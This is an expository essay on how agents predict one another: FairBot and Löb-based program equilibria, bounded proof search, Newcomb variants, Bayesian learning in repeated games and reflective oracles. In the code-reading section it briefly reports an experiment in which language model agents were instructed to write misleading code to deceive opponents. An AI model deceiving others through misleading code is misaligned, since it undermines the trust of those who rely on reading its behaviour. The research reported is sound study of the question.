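The derivation never runs either program. It uses only the fact that each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will. Two FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, unlike two CliqueBots. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even if they use formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

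When two copiers use a counter to end the chain of simulations, their default action determines what both do. FairBot's default action is to defect, yet two FairBots cooperate. They do so because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation happens once it is provable. CupodBot is the mirror image of FairBot and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument with the actions exchanged, two CupodBots with large budgets both defect.

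### What the budget must allow

In a 2019 journal article, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It concerns a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with budget *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the system also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For two FairBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*.

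How fast *f* must grow depends on how much longer the proofs get at each step of Löb's argument. A proof about a particular *k* has to include *k*, which takes about log₂*k* binary digits, or 20 for a budget of a million. Step 2 also requires a proof that another proof exists, and this proof may be longer than the one it verifies. If verifying a proof of *n* characters takes a proof of *E*(*n*) characters, then *f*(*k*) must outgrow *E*(*c*·log *k*) for every constant *c*.

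Critch expects *E*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical systems. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system: *E* grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough, because any power of log *k* eventually falls below *k*, though *k* may have to be very large. With the constants set to 1, (log₂*k*)^16 stays below *k* only when *k* is more than about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold could be much lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound on the cost. If the budget is too small for any relevant proof, both FairBots defect.

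These results are consistent with the finding that two programs can't run each other in full, because the proof that FairBot cooperates does not repeat FairBot's search and can be far shorter. Searching every 200-character text in a 50-character alphabet would mean checking about 10^340 texts. Duclaux and colleagues call FairBot's search computationally impractical and work out what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

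Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different budgets. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its budget, that its opponent will cooperate. The budget needs an extra allowance for opponents with long code, since a proof about a program has to refer to its text. If *E* is proportional to *n*, this allowance has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the opponent's text. With this allowance, any two fair programs cooperate with each other once both budgets are above some threshold.

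### Why FairBot is never exploited

FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, such a proof guarantees that the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot, unlike GroundedCopy, never earns −1, whatever its opponent or budget.

Two FairBots with large enough budgets therefore form a program equilibrium. Each earns 2, and a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot earns 0.

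No program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, even if the two run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Critch considers the objection that a second FairBot would do better to print "defect" in this setup, because by the time it prints its answer, the first has already found its proof and can't be affected. But a program that printed "defect" would be a different program from FairBot, and the first FairBot's proof is about the program that actually runs.

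Like GroundedCopy, FairBot has the weakness of cooperating even with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot doesn't defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it is never exploited.

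The second proof needs a stronger formal system than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove this false statement. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This also follows from Löb's theorem. If *p* is a contradiction, □*p* → *p* means that the system is consistent, so a system that proved it would also prove *p*.

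PrudentBot therefore looks for its second proof in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano Arithmetic for both proofs, it would not cooperate with itself.

### When a search fails

A similar problem arises for programs with limited budgets. If a search for a proof of *p* fails, there is no proof of *p* with at most *k* characters. The system can always prove that the search fails, since it can go through all the candidates one by one, but such a proof may be much longer than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues use the following program to show that a proof of failure does not always fit within the same budget:

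```
AntiBot(opponent):
    go through every proof of at most k characters
    if one proves that AntiBot defects against opponent:  cooperate
    otherwise:                                            defect
```

If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate and the system would have proved something false. Since the system is sound, the search must fail, so AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer. This means the system can't always show within *k* characters that a search failed and what the program did next, because doing so for AntiBot would prove that it defects.

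The few lines above prove that AntiBot defects, but they assume that the system is sound. This is the diagonal argument again, applied to proofs instead of predictions. A search with a larger budget can find that AntiBot defects, just as a predictor with more steps can predict Contrarian.

Whether an agent can prove what another will do matters when its choice depends on the other's failed search. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBot its search must fail, so it always cooperates. FairBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof, within its own budget, that this search fails. Nobody knows whether it does. If it does, each program earns 2. If not, FairBot defects and earns 3, while CupodTrollBot earns −1.

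The answer depends on an open question about the length of proofs. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction in a few more lines, including the one CupodTrollBot is looking for. So a proof that a search of budget *k* fails can be extended slightly to show that there is no contradiction within about *k* characters. If FairBot's search succeeds for large *k*, the system can therefore prove Con(*k*) in about *k* characters.

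It is unknown whether such short proofs exist. The best general result, which Duclaux and colleagues trace to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, is that a proof of Con(*n*) needs at least *n*^ε characters for some positive ε. If ε were one half, a proof for *n* equal to a million would need at least 1,000 characters, which doesn't rule out short proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues study the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself. They settle 69, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. They also construct a PrudentBot with a limited budget. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself if proofs of failure fit within that budget, and otherwise defects against both. Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem by using a stronger formal system for the second proof. Duclaux and colleagues argue that the only equivalent for programs with budgets is a larger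 budget.

### FairBot against CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) listed the outcome of FairBot against CupodBot as an open problem. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Löb's theorem doesn't help directly, because neither program is trying to prove a statement that its own success would make true.

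Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem for their formal system by exchanging the two actions. The system has one symbol for cooperating and one for defecting, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions in the bots' code turns FairBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBot.

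FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with FairBot. Swapping the actions turns this into the statement that FairBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which is impossible because FairBot is never exploited. Therefore both searches fail, so FairBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1.

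Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, but neither finds one within its budget, however large that budget is.

The argument depends on the formal system treating cooperation and defection symmetrically, so that swapping them leaves the length of a proof unchanged. Defining cooperation as 1 and defection as 0 would not guarantee this. Duclaux and colleagues also had to design the names of programs within formulas so that the swap turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's.

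### Checking the proofs by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They say it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough proof-search budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent.

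Let *p* be the statement that DIMCID defects and *q* the statement that its opponent defects. "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" means the same as "*p* or *q*". A proof of *p* easily gives a proof of "*p* or *q*", and that proof makes DIMCID defect. So if *p* is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, *p* is therefore provable whatever the opponent does.

To avoid such errors, Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The largest part, about 96,000 lines, proves that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work, which Critch's theorem requires. Critch had relied on a general estimate of that amount.

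The researchers chose the definitions and the statements to prove, but AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them. But the kernel can't check whether the definitions capture what the researchers meant, so readers still have to examine ten basic definitions and trust the existing library of mathematical logic that the work relies on.

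### A weak predictor and a strong agent

Proof also lets a predictor be right about an agent with much more computing power than its own. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a transparent box that holds $1,000.

Suppose the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has done. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, which quotes Gary Drescher on this problem, presents it as a case where more computing power seems to hurt. Once the agent knows what is in the opaque box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent's long calculation, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that reliably took one box would get $1,000,000. Slepnev had written about a similar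 case in 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. They use Peano Arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest payoff, $1,001,000, then does the same for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

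In the first version, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic without limit, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent cannot carry out the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove that it will take one box if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it will. From this it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

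In the second version, the agent's search is unlimited and the predictor's is limited. The agent can trace the predictor's whole calculation, so it can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent in the first version does better because it proves how its action and the prediction are connected, without first learning what the prediction is. A comment on the post points out that the agent in the second version cannot prove that the predictor's formal system is consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter is still worried that the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 but does not prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

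*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* takes another of Slepnev's examples, which doesn't involve formal proofs, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid the number they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose the agent simulates the human and then writes the number that pays it the most. A human who understands this can predict the agent's response without simulating it, and can write 9 so that the agent gets at most 1.

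### Language models as readers of code

An agent could also predict what a program will do by reading its code informally, as a human programmer would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models do this. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to find the correct answers.

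A model might recognise a well-known strategy such as tit-for-tat by its name instead of working out what the code does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore removed all comments and also tested a masked version of the code with uninformative class names, and an obfuscated version in which random strings replaced every name. These are some of the results, with "step by step" meaning that the prompt told the model to reason before answering:

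| Model | Original names | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, direct answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Removing the names made little difference to the best models, so they were not just recognising familiar strategies by name. Reasoning step by step greatly helped Mistral Small, which did worse than a coin toss without it. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomise. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may understate what newer ones can do.

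The task is also easier than predicting an opponent in a program game. The strategies play against an opponent that always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that is predicting the model.

Predictions that are right 84% of the time could still support cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it predicts that its opponent will, and its predictions are correct with probability *a* whatever the opponent does. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the opponent's expected payoff is 3*a* − 1 for cooperating and 3(1 − *a*) for defecting, so cooperating is better if *a* is above 2/3. At *a* = 0.84, the expected payoffs are 1.52 and 0.48.

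This assumes that the opponent can't choose code that the reader is especially likely to misjudge. An opponent that found a defecting program that the reader always mistook for a cooperative one would earn 3 every time. FairBot can't be fooled this way, because no way of writing a defecting program makes it provable that the program cooperates. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language model agents write programs for repeated games, and told some of them to use deception, including misleading code. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. This is some evidence that misleading a reader is difficult, but the experiment used only one model, Kimi K2, for all the agents.

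### Opaque systems

Reading an opponent's code helps little if its behavior comes from a neural network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that a network's parameters are a long list of numbers with no clear structure, and that different lists can produce the same behavior. Feeding one network's parameters into another would take a lot of computation, and it is unclear how the second network could interpret them.

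Rice's theorem, which Lin and colleagues also cite, is not the main obstacle here. It extends the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, so no method can answer such a question correctly for all programs. FairBot can work without an answer for every program because it defects when it finds no proof. And a network that performs a fixed number of operations always stops, so one can prove what it does on a given input by writing out the calculation.

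This proof is at least as long as the calculation. For a network that performs a billion operations, it would have more than a billion lines, and finding it by going through all shorter texts is infeasible. A much shorter proof is possible for FairBot because its code states the condition under which it cooperates. A network's parameters contain no such statement, and nobody knows a general way to extract one. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that research on the internal workings of neural networks could help identify features that other agents can reason about.

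Lin and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having agents act through ordinary source code, which language models read and respond to. This makes the agents' strategies readable, but Lin and colleagues describe the models as approximate interpreters. The models' predictions can be wrong, so an agent that relies on them loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

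## Can an agent learn to predict agents of its own kind?

### Learning from a list of strategies

An agent that cannot read its opponent's code can still learn from the opponent's actions if they play the same game many times. In Bayesian learning, the standard account, the agent starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using and a probability for each. A strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action after every possible history of play. After each round, the agent multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability that strategy assigned to the action the opponent just took, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

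Suppose the matcher in matching pennies considers three strategies the mismatcher might be using. It gives probability 0.8 to tossing a fair coin every round, 0.1 to "always heads" and 0.1 to "always tails". The mismatcher then shows heads five times in a row. A fair coin does this one time in 32, so its weight falls to 0.8/32 = 0.025, while "always heads" stays at 0.1 and "always tails" falls to 0. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, "always heads" has probability 0.8 and the fair coin 0.2, so the matcher expects heads in the sixth round with probability 0.9.

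Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who learn in this way in a game that repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best reply to its beliefs. Those beliefs must contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is really using. Kalai and Lehrer prove that, under these conditions, the players eventually predict the future course of the game accurately and play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational.

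When the opponent does not randomise, a grain of truth is enough for prediction. Let *w* be the probability that the learner first gives to the true strategy. The true strategy predicts every action with certainty, so the probability that the learner's whole list initially gave to the actions seen so far can never fall below *w*. But this probability at least halves each time the learner gives the opponent's actual next action a probability of one half or less. If *w* is 1/1,000, that can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts, because ten halvings would bring the probability down to 1/1,024 or less.

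The condition is easy to meet in some games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses Kalai and Lehrer's example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has a list of strategies the opponent might use. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, and defects permanently after that round or after any earlier defection. Once either player has defected, the best reply is therefore to defect forever. Before that, the best reply is to keep cooperating, perhaps stopping one round before the opponent is likely to stop. This best reply is also on the list, so both players can have a grain of truth.

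### Why the best reply is often missing

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) uses the list of three strategies for matching pennies as an example of a list that does not contain its own best replies. A matcher who sees heads in the first round can rule out "always tails", so a best reply is to show heads from then on. This means copying the opponent's first action forever, which is not on the list. If the mismatcher has the same list, one of its best replies is to show the opposite of the matcher's first action forever, which is not on the list either.

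Suppose both players use these strategies and both show heads in the first round. From the second round on, the matcher always shows heads and the mismatcher always shows tails, so the matcher loses every time. The matcher has seen heads once and then tails every time, and only the fair coin on its list could produce that sequence. It is therefore certain that it faces a fair coin and expects to break even whatever it shows, so it can go on losing forever.

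Adding the two new strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to the longer list may be even more complicated. Nachbar proves a general result about lists he calls neutral. A neutral list does not depend on the payoffs, treats the players and their actions symmetrically, and includes trivial variants of its strategies, such as versions with the actions renamed. For every randomised strategy, it also includes a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised one might take. One example is the list of all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds.

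The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If the players care little enough about future rounds, no beliefs can meet two requirements at once for both players:

- Each player can learn to predict any strategy on the opponent's list.
- Each player has a best reply on its own list.

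In matching pennies and rock, paper, scissors, this holds however much the players care about the future.

The proof for matching pennies is another diagonal argument. Suppose a deterministic strategy *s* on the matcher's list is a best reply to its beliefs. By neutrality, the mismatcher's list contains a strategy that always does the opposite of *s*. Against this strategy, *s* loses every round. If the matcher could learn to predict every strategy on the mismatcher's list, it would eventually foresee these losses and do better by changing its play, which contradicts the assumption that *s* is a best reply. Randomising does not help, because if a randomised strategy is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomised one might take, and a neutral list contains at least one of these.

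Nachbar's theorem shows that keeping an open mind about the opponent does not guarantee successful learning. He does not claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. He extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not everything on the list. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent with best replies in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

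### Forecasts and exact indifference

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a negative result without assuming any list, or even that the players are Bayesian. Their players repeatedly play matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff. These amounts are drawn from a continuous range and stay fixed for the whole game. Each player knows its own payoffs but only the distribution of the other's. The players are perfectly rational, may care about the future to any degree short of valuing all rounds equally, and base their forecasts only on the actions they have seen.

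If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of its forecasts of the other's odds does not shrink to zero.

The argument is simplest when players care only about the current round. If both forecasts are nearly right, at least one player must be randomising, because in matching pennies, if both actions were certain and correctly predicted, one player would gain by switching. A rational player randomises only if it expects the same payoff from both actions. Suppose the matcher gets 1.1 instead of 1 when both show heads, and its other payoffs are unchanged. It is then indifferent only if it forecasts that its opponent will show heads with probability exactly 20/41, or about 0.488.

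After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, or about a million, so the matcher's forecast can take at most that many values. The chance that a payoff from a continuous range makes the matcher exactly indifferent at one of those values is zero. The same holds after any number of rounds. Foster and Young show that when players care about the future, good forecasts would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which also has probability zero.

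An outside observer might not notice that the players fail to predict each other. Suppose each player in matching pennies assumes that the other's next action will follow its past frequencies, a rule known as fictitious play. The long-run frequencies then approach those of the equilibrium, even though each player typically takes a definite action that the other fails to predict.

The result depends heavily on strict rationality. The argument would not apply to a player willing to lose a tiny amount, because that player could randomise whenever it was nearly indifferent.

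### AIXI is missing from its own list

A natural candidate for a complete list is a list of every computable possibility. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses such a list. It considers every computable environment, including any computable players in it, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. If each extra binary digit halves a program's weight, the halving argument shows that a deterministic environment with a program of *n* digits can surprise AIXI at most *n* times.

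However, AIXI is not computable. To weigh the programs, it would have to know which of them produce the observations it has made and which run forever without producing anything. No program can work this out in general. An environment that contains another AIXI is therefore not guaranteed to be computable, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not guarantee that two AIXIs will learn to predict each other.

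Limiting AIXI's resources does not solve the problem, because an agent that considers only programs that answer within *T* steps, and runs all of them to the deadline, takes more than *T* steps itself. Adding power, such as a halting oracle (an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program stops), does not help either. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines but not, in general, another machine with a halting oracle.

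### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this with a different imaginary device, a reflective oracle. Given a program and a probability *p*, the oracle is used to determine whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may randomise and may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

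Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were above one half, the program would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no. If *x* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer yes. The only consistent value is *x* = ½, where the program returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle can answer at random.

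A contrary program of this kind could falsify every exact prediction of its odds, but with a reflective oracle it cannot be certain whether the probability is exactly one half. It can narrow the probability down as far as it likes by asking about different values of *p*, but its response at the threshold depends on a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that is consistent in this way for all such programs at once.

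Two agents can use the oracle to play matching pennies. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the mismatcher shows heads with probability *q*. The matcher then expects *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. It writes a test program that returns 1 with probability

½ + ½(*q* − (1 − *q*)) = *q*,

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If the answer is yes, the matcher shows heads. The test program obtains *q* implicitly, by containing the mismatcher's program, but the matcher never runs it. Each agent asks the oracle one question and then acts, so there is no regress.

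If the matcher shows heads with probability *p*, the mismatcher's test program returns 1 with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* were above one half, the mismatcher would always show tails, so the matcher would too, and *p* would be 0. If *p* were below one half, the mismatcher would always show heads, so the matcher would too, and *p* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *p* is one half. The same reasoning applies to *q*, so the oracle must answer each agent's question by tossing a fair coin.

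Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. The oracle therefore makes the agents randomise in the right proportions, which neither Holmes nor Moriarty had a reason to do. It also coordinates the agents, because in a game with several equilibria, which one they play depends on the oracle they share.

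### A list that contains its own best replies

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) apply reflective oracles to learning. The list now contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Some programs never return an action, but the oracle's answers assign the missing probability to actions, so every program corresponds to a strategy.

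An agent with beliefs over this list can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes. It then asks the oracle which action is better, as in matching pennies, and the oracle's answer also settles exact ties. This procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the agent's best reply is on the list. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that such an agent has a grain of truth even among "other Bayesian agents of equal power", meaning agents in the same computational class.

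Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out because the new list is not neutral. Some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart on the list. One such strategy relies on a numbering of all the programs that can consult the oracle. In round *t*, it uses the oracle to find which action program *t* is more likely to take, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list is program *t* for some *t*, and in round *t* the randomised strategy never does what that program does.

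Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it needs payoffs from a continuous range, and almost all numbers in such a range are uncomputable. Restricting payoffs to computable numbers is a mild assumption, since any payoff written with finitely many digits is computable. But it allows the oracle to make two actions exactly equal in value, because the oracle has some freedom in how it treats programs that never return an action. The players' exact indifference then comes from the oracle rather than from anything they have learned.

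### Guesses that eventually settle

The 2016 paper mainly addresses players who do not know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players with beliefs over the oracle-based list eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little enough about the future come close to tossing fair coins, although the definition of a Bayesian player does not require randomising.

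Ordinary Bayesian players may fail when the game is unknown, because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. With suitable beliefs, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1, even if the players do not know at first that other players exist.

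These strategies can be limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converges on the right value, without indicating how close the current guess is. For example, the halting problem is limit-computable. A program can guess whether another program will stop by running it, guessing "never stops" at first and switching to "stops" if it does. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but a guess of "never stops" may still change after a million steps.

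This makes reflective oracles closer to ordinary computation than their original definition suggested, but it does not give an agent a usable method. An agent that must act after a fixed number of steps can use its current guess, but the theorem does not limit how wrong that guess may be.

The players must also use the same oracle. Suppose two players want to drive on the same side of the road, and each has its own oracle. One oracle may support the equilibrium in which both drive on the left, and the other may support the equilibrium in which both drive on the right. Each oracle is consistent, but players who follow them will collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming a shared oracle in general, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

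### Agents that predict their own actions

The Bayesian players described so far have beliefs about the rest of the world but treat their own next action as a free choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe complete universes, including the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions along with their observations, so what they learn about themselves can change what they expect of others. For example, if two agents come from the same base model, one may treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate.

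Suppose an agent in this Prisoner's Dilemma believes that, whether it cooperates or defects, its opponent will make the same choice with probability *r*. Cooperating then looks better if *r* is above 2/3, by the same calculation as for an opponent that reads the agent's code and predicts its choice correctly with probability *r*. An agent that is certain it faces an exact copy of itself expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting.

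Choosing this way, by treating one's own action as evidence about what others do, is called evidential decision theory. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the opponent's, so the opponent is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does, and defecting always earns 1 more. Two such agents defect against each other even if they are identical and predict each other perfectly. The outcome therefore changes with how an agent uses its predictions, not with their accuracy. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

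Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, if they have a grain of truth, converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is close to a best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the agents are. This does not guarantee cooperation. An agent that puts *r* at one half defects, and if it never cooperates, it gets no direct evidence of how its opponent would respond to cooperation.

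In their main example, the agents initially give more weight to universes with shorter programs, as AIXI does. This favors universes with similar agents, because the code those agents share need appear only once. If each agent's program has 1,000 digits, two copies need little more than 1,000 digits between them, while two unrelated programs may need 2,000. The agents rely on reflective oracles for their grain of truth.

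### Learners with limited budgets

For an agent with limited computing power, computation can be a greater obstacle than the number of observations. A learner that gives equal weight to every program of 100 binary digits can be surprised at most 100 times by a deterministic opponent whose program is among them. But there are about 10^30 such programs, and running one step of each would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

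Limiting the strategies that players may use can also prevent good replies. Nachbar considers players who can think without limit but must choose a strategy from a neutral list, which a referee then plays for them. His theorem implies that if the players can learn to predict every strategy on the list, they cannot all choose best replies. If the list contains only deterministic strategies, some player cannot even choose one that stays close to a best reply throughout the game. He proves this second result also for the list of all finite programs, including those that toss coins, when players care little enough about the future.

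Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not ensure even approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite number of rounds.

Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as idealised models of current AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict both actions and observations. But current agents have limited computation and no reflective oracle, so the convergence theorems do not apply to them directly. A limited agent can still have a grain of truth if its opponents use strategies from a short list that contains its own best replies, as in Kalai and Lehrer's Prisoner's Dilemma example. The agent then needs some reason to expect its opponents to use only strategies on that list.

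## What does an agent's past behaviour rule out about its next action?

### Crossing off candidates

An observer can draw some conclusions from a Bayesian learner's list of strategies without giving them any probabilities. It crosses off every procedure that would have acted differently from the agent at some point in the record, and then works out what each remaining procedure would do next. The set of actions that at least one of them would take is a behavioral constraint. If *H* is the list and *s* is the next situation, the constraint is

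{*h*(*s*) : *h* is in *H* and fits the record}.

If the agent's real procedure is deterministic and on the list (the grain of truth condition), the agent cannot take an action outside this set. If all the remaining procedures give the same action in *s*, the set contains only that action, even if many procedures remain.

If the list of candidate programs includes every program, a finite record of an agent's behaviour rules out no next action. Suppose an opponent has cooperated for 1,000 rounds. A program that always cooperates fits this record, and so does one that counts the rounds and defects in round 1,001. For any record and any next action, there is a program that replays the record from a stored table and then takes that action. With two actions, there are 2,048 possible sequences of 11 moves. Observing the first ten moves eliminates all but two sequences, which differ only in the eleventh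 move.

Favoring short programs is an assumption about the agent, and it makes defection unlikely without ruling it out. The counting program is longer than the simpler one because it has to store the number 1,000, which takes about ten binary digits. If each extra digit halves a program's weight, as it can in AIXI, the counting program gets roughly a thousandth of the simpler one's weight.

### Consistent choices

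Economists use constraints of this kind to study consumers. They assume that all of a consumer's purchases serve one fixed set of preferences. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, called revealed preference, in 1938.

If a consumer buys bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, it shows that it likes X at least as much as Y. If Y would have left money over, it shows that it likes X strictly more, because otherwise it would have been better off buying Y and spending the change on something extra. A consistent consumer never shows, directly or through a chain of other purchases, both that it likes X at least as much as Y and that it likes Y strictly more than X.

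Suppose apples and pears each cost 1, and an agent with an income of 10 buys 4 apples and 6 pears. The price of apples then rises to 2 and the agent's income to 14. It can now buy up to 7 apples, and it can still afford its old bundle, which costs 2 × 4 + 6 = 14. If it spends all its income and buys *x* apples, it buys 14 − 2*x* pears. At the old prices, this new bundle would have cost *x* + (14 − 2*x*) = 14 − *x*.

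| Apples | Pears | Cost at the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |

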